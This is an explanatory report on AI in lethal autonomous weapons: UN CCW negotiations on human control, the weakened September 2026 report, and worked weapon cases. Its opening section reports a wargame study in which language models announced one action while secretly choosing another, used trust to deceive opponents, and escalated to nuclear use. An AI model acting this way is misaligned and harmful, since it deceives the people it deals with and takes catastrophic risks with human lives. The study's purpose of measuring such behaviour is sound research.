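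Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an action and secretly chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that were described only in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model knew.

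In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or put nuclear forces on alert. Actual use was less common:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the figures for all-out war represent one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action both times, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war, though one of those choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

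The models often predicted each other's moves well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war. Deadlines made the forecasts much less dependable. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons. On the next turn, facing defeat, GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign. Gemini's forecast fitted GPT-5.2's earlier moves, but the approaching deadline had changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. A weapon that learns how soldiers behave in ordinary fighting could misjudge them in the same way when they are surrounded or about to surrender.

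### What the games can and cannot measure

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But they do not show how much more aggressive the models are than human players would be, because no people played the same games and a nuclear strike in a game kills nobody. The scenarios also gave one side a leader inclined to take risks. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the story. All three models are now out of date, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since tested frontier models on a wider range of decisions, including arms control.

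The games also put the models in the place of a head of state, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can tell a farmer from a soldier. They are better evidence that understanding a situation and acting well in it are different abilities. Claude predicted its opponents accurately and used what it had learned to deceive them. At low levels of conflict it usually did what it had announced, which built trust, but once the conflict turned nuclear it mostly went further than it had said. A commander might be impressed by how well such a model understands the enemy and still not want it to make decisions.

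### Unreliable for now, or never the machine's decision

Amodei's argument is about the models of February 2026 and might not apply to better ones. If a weapon passed thousands of realistic trials against clever opponents, and the guardrails he asked for existed, his stated reasons for refusing would no longer apply to it. He presumably thinks this is possible, since he offered to help with the research.

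People who think that decisions to kill belong to human beings would object even to a weapon that passed its reliability tests. Schwarz and Renic hold this view on moral grounds, and others argue that the law requires a human to decide. They could have supported Anthropic's refusal in February, but their agreement with Amodei would end once the weapon passed. A failed test does not prove them right, since the next model may pass.

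Payne's games raise a problem for both positions. A developer could train a model to concede more readily, and it might then start fewer nuclear wars, but it might also give in to every threat. Even with a more capable model, somebody has to choose how much risk a weapon should take with the lives of soldiers and civilians before anyone can test whether it behaves as intended.

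## Human control in the UN draft rules

The Pentagon's directive binds only the American military. Diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on rules for every country under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

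The group adopted its final report in September 2026. The report kept a basic requirement of human judgement and control but dropped several measures specified in the December 2025 version.

### The measures in the December 2025 version

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) applies to weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person has set the parameters of its targets or it destroys only objects. Under the text's central requirement, states must have "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to use such weapons lawfully.

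Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean magazine article on the negotiations, reports that Pakistan's delegation explained how judgement differs from control. Judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting, changing or stopping an attack. A person can have one without the other. An operator who can stop an attack but sees only the words "armoured vehicle, 97 percent" has control but little basis for judgement. A commander who has considered a target carefully but cannot recall the weapon has exercised judgement but no longer has control.

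The meaning of "context-appropriate" is less clear. At a consultation in May 2025, the chair was still asking delegations what it meant and whether control exercised before launch would count (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Some flexibility is sensible, since people cannot supervise a ship's defences during a missile attack as they would a drone over a town. But a government could use the phrase to argue that its context calls for hardly any control.

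The text then lists measures that states "should" take. One is to have a human assess the legal obligations, with particular attention to how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. The text doesn't specify when, so a commander could make the assessment once, before launch, for everything the weapon might find, without ever seeing any of the targets.

Another measure is to limit the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. These limits reduce the number of objects the weapon could misjudge and the time in which the facts could change, without requiring the weapon to understand anything.

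Under the draft rules, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during an attack. This would stop a drone that finds no tanks from switching to trucks on its own. It would not stop the drone's owners from lowering its threshold because the enemy has painted its trucks, since people would be making that change. It also would not help if the mission stayed the same but the surroundings changed, for example if refugees put up canvas covers against the rain.

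Under the draft rules, it should be possible to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can deactivate would still qualify if it switched itself off. An American statement to the group, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), had given the examples of rounds that self-destruct in flight and torpedoes that sink if they miss.

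Finally, states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". Article 36 had proposed several of these ideas years earlier, including limits on the time and place of use and a ban on systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force.

### What changed in 2026

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a new rolling text from June, a draft report from July and a revised draft from 3 September. The July draft was in some ways stronger than the December text. It required the weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September,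 urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, but they weakened it over the next four days.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Yes | Yes | No deletion reported |
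| Limit on the number of attacks | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| No change of mission by the system alone | Yes | Yes | Removed or weakened |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Yes | Yes | No deletion reported |
| Use only against military objects | Yes | Removed | No restoration reported |
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No | Yes | Removed |
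| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | Removed |

It is uncertain whether the rule on changing missions was deleted. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions. But according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record a few hours before the adoption that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Some rule of this kind was evidently still in the text that afternoon.

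Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that the final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, and that it refers only to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to all international law. The narrower legal reference matters if police forces acquire such weapons, because human rights law restricts the use of force much more tightly than humanitarian law does.

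Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that most of the cuts came on the last day, in a closed session without UN cameras or civil society observers. It also reports that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), based on the same Post report, says the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

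### The arguments over the deletions

Hankyoreh 21 reported that, in the formal sessions, Israel objected to the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require anyone to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States called the ban redundant because another paragraph already said that LAWS must comply with international law. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text for a long time without objections and fully reflected existing law.

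Israel was right that surprises are common in war, but the ban applied only to what humanitarian law already required "in the circumstances of their use". The American argument is better, because if the ban only restated the law, the duty still exists without it. However, the text no longer explicitly applies that duty to machines, whose behaviour can be unusually hard to anticipate.

Russia, India and Israel said words such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative answered with definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. Traceability seems the hardest of the four to argue against, because investigators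 need such records to rerun the software after a wrongful strike.

States separately disputed the order of the words "control and human judgment". Portugal, Pakistan and others feared that this wording would allow a machine to exercise the control by itself. Greece also preferred the older wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The United States had said in 2020 that humanitarian law does not require "human control" as such. Türkiye said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

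The chair also made the definition more precise by explaining that it depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished between a category of targets and a specific group. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation of tanks, they have chosen the targets. If they have only set the weapon to look for tanks, the weapon selects the targets and the definition applies to it. This distinction doesn't settle how to classify the weapon if the formation scatters before it arrives. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on the definition, raises the possibility of consensus without agreement.

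### Three places to put the controls

The measures in the draft resemble a scheme that Boulanin and colleagues set out in their 2020 report for SIPRI and the ICRC. They grouped the ways people can control an autonomous weapon into three types:

- **Controls on the weapon:** limits on its targets, its tasks, how long and where it operates and how much damage it can do, along with mechanisms that shut it down.
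- **Controls on the surroundings:** using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates, for example with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones.
- **Controls through human–machine interaction:** letting people supervise the weapon and intervene, with the training and displays they need to do so.

The three controls can partly replace each other. A weapon with a crude target profile may be acceptable without supervision in an empty desert. Near a town, the same weapon needs a better profile, closer supervision or both. Controls on the surroundings are especially useful when the software is unreliable, because they work whatever the cause of its errors. But they are hard to maintain. Even if an army warns civilians to stay out of an area, some will be unable to leave and others will come back for their belongings.

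The two schools among Boulanin and colleagues' experts disagreed over whether such controls only compensate for technical limits or the law will always require human judgement. We can see which measures depend on this disagreement by imagining a weapon that never misclassifies anything.

If a weapon could classify targets perfectly, someone who sees human control as compensation for a machine's limitations would find limits on target types largely unnecessary, since their main purpose is to keep the weapon away from objects it might confuse. A time limit would still be useful, because even a perfect classifier could not account for a change in the commander's plan or the start of a ceasefire unless someone could update it. The two sides disagree mainly about the need for a human legal assessment. Someone who thinks the law reserves this judgement for humans would require the assessment even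 for a perfect weapon, and would want it to cover the particular attack and not just the weapon's general performance.

The term "context-appropriate" suited both sides because the weapon's technical quality could count as part of the context. States could therefore agree on the measures for now without settling whether better technology would ever make them unnecessary.

### Levels of supervision

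The draft requires control without saying how closely an operator must follow each attack. Noel Sharkey offered a more exact vocabulary in *Staying in the loop* (2016), which distinguishes five levels of supervisory control:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
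4. A program selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 the ideal if the person knows the situation around the target and has time to think. He accepts level 2 if the person deliberates about each target on the list. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency of someone who only has to say yes to look for reasons to agree. Level 4 is worse because silence counts as approval, and at level 5 nobody is in a position to object.

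The difference between levels 2 and 3 depends more on time than on software. An officer with 45 seconds for each target, like the one Manson described using Maven, may formally be choosing from a list but has little time to deliberate. The levels also don't measure the quality of the information. The Kabul strike was a level 1 attack with eight hours for deliberation. Reviewers relying on an outdated database, as apparently happened with the school in Minab, can approve a wrong target at any level that includes human review.

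### Certification before the attack

Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification," which Heller supports. It would put the human decision earlier, when people approve the kind of target and test the weapon. Cummings doubts that an operator who watches the weapon in the last seconds adds much.

In practice, Cummings's position is closer to the ICRC's than it sounds, because both want the important decisions made before activation. But if a weapon performed better than people in tests, Cummings would allow it to operate without close supervision, while the ICRC would still limit its targets and surroundings.

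Certification suits a task that stays the same between the test and the attack, such as striking a bunker. The bunker doesn't move, so engineers can measure how often a missile finds it. For a vehicle in a street, the test would have to include the traffic, the weather, the enemy's tricks and the people nearby. The certificate also has to lapse when the software changes. The rolling text of December 2025 called for a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, but Hankyoreh 21 lists this among the provisions missing from the final report. People who prefer certification to supervision therefore have as much reason to regret the September cuts as the ICRC does.

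### The ban the ICRC wants

The ICRC considers limits and supervision insufficient for weapons that target people. In August it proposed a new paragraph that would prohibit LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people. The wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines.

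The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions civilians, wounded and surrendering soldiers, and the ban on ordering that there be no survivors. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of the weapons. That concern does not depend on how well the weapons identify targets, since a perfectly accurate weapon would be even more useful to a government that wanted to shoot demonstrators.

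The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that has carried soldiers and then gone back to carrying passengers. The bus looks the same throughout, so a classifier could not determine from its shape when it stopped being a lawful target. A tank doesn't revert to civilian use this way. The drawback of the rule is that an autonomous weapon could not attack a pickup truck with a mounted machine gun, which many armed groups use, if the truck is a military objective only because of how it is used.

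The proposed ban on targeting people would mainly remove the cases in which a weapon has to determine who a person is and what they intend. It would not protect everyone in or near other targets. A weapon aimed at a tank will kill the crew, including a crew member who was about to surrender, and perhaps a passer-by. The rest of the draft would have to deal with such cases.

### A missile defence on a ship

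Suppose a warship far from land has an automatic gun like the Phalanx. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, which is too short for anyone to usefully approve each target. The crew can only decide when to switch the gun to automatic and be ready to switch it off, which is level 4 at best. Sharkey classes such defences separately, as weapons that sense and react to military objects.

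The Phalanx can still hit the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, strips of metal that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and several rounds struck the Missouri. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. An inquiry found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range, so the mistake was partly human.

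Limits on target type address most errors of this kind. A target profile restricted to fast, low objects on a collision course excludes most aircraft, and would have excluded the climbing airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. Time limits reduce the risk to friendly aircraft if the crew uses automatic mode only when it expects an attack. A short range and rounds that self-destruct before they reach a neighbouring ship also help.

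The human legal assessment is comparatively easy, because a missile about to hit the ship is a military objective in any circumstances. It has nobody aboard and cannot surrender. The crew can largely answer the remaining questions, about nearby ships and aircraft, in advance.

None of the measures helps with a missile that the gun fails to recognise, and a limit on the number of attacks could weaken the defence. If the gun had to stop after five engagements, an enemy could get past it by sending six missiles. States that opposed a general limit had a reasonable objection for weapons like this one, but a rule could have exempted missile defences.

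### A loitering munition over a town

A loitering munition is a drone that circles above an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Say that a commander sends one over a town to find truck-mounted rocket launchers, which are military by nature, and that jamming will probably cut the radio link. Several kinds of error remain possible:

| Possible error | Measure that helps | What it leaves |
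|---|---|---|
| A crane truck matches the launcher profile | Narrow target types, small area, short duration | Look-alikes within the area during that time |
| Children are standing beside a real launcher | Human legal assessment, repeated just before the strike | People who arrive after the last look |
| The launcher's crew is surrendering | Operator who can break off the attack | Every surrender after the link fails |
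| A ceasefire begins | Deactivation, or a timer that disarms the munition | Attacks before the signal or the deadline |
| The munition finds no launcher and picks another kind of target | No change of mission without a human | False matches with the original profile |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the simple limits can do. Suppose that there is no launcher in the town, that the munition examines 500 civilian vehicles in 20 minutes, and that it wrongly matches one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

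1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39 percent.

If the commander allows only five minutes, which means about 125 vehicles, the chance falls to 12 percent. If the commander allows the full 20 minutes but an operator catches 80 percent of the false matches on a live picture, it is about 10 percent. With both the five-minute limit and the operator, it is between 2 and 3 percent, although the software is equally accurate in all four cases.

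A limit on the number of attacks matters for a swarm of loitering munitions but not for a single one, which can attack only once. If a commander sent 20 of them over 20 similar towns for 20 minutes each, without an operator, about eight would probably strike a civilian vehicle. A rule that stopped the whole operation after two strikes, until someone had checked what they hit, would prevent most of the harm, though it would need a working link between the munitions. The September report no longer contains such a limit.

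Time limits help less when the concern is people near a real launcher. In 20 minutes a person can walk more than 1.5 kilometres, so the commander's assessment of who is near the target may be useless by the time of the strike. A two-minute limit would reduce that distance to about 170 metres, but few commanders would send a loitering munition for so short a time. If jamming prevents a human from checking the target just before the strike, the commander can only decide whether to launch at all. The law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, which suggests that a commander who could use a piloted drone with a working link should do so.

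Such weapons already exist in some form. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) recounts an attack two years earlier in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Killing everyone in a field that holds only enemy soldiers could comply with the rules that protect civilians, but it would be unlawful if one of the soldiers was trying to surrender. Over a town, it would be an indiscriminate attack. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute, argues that the current proposals also leave an enforcement gap when a weapon has operated without human control.

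### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch reported that by September 76 states supported treaty negotiations, including a majority of the convention's members (70). During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes these 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

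Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that governments had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria had warned at a preparatory meeting in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

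Russia had told the same meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. At the conference it raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough. The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. On 18 November, during the talks, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

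Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another on the last night of negotiations. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him, but the outcome matches his account.

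The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. Only afterwards will states decide, by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so Russia or the United States can veto the binding version. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), it renewed its call on 3 December for a ban on weapons that target people.

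Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to act outside the CCW. Canada and others did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after the CCW had agreed only on restrictions, and most of the world joined their treaty. Russia, China and the United States did not join, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached the same way could bind many armies but not those building the most advanced systems.
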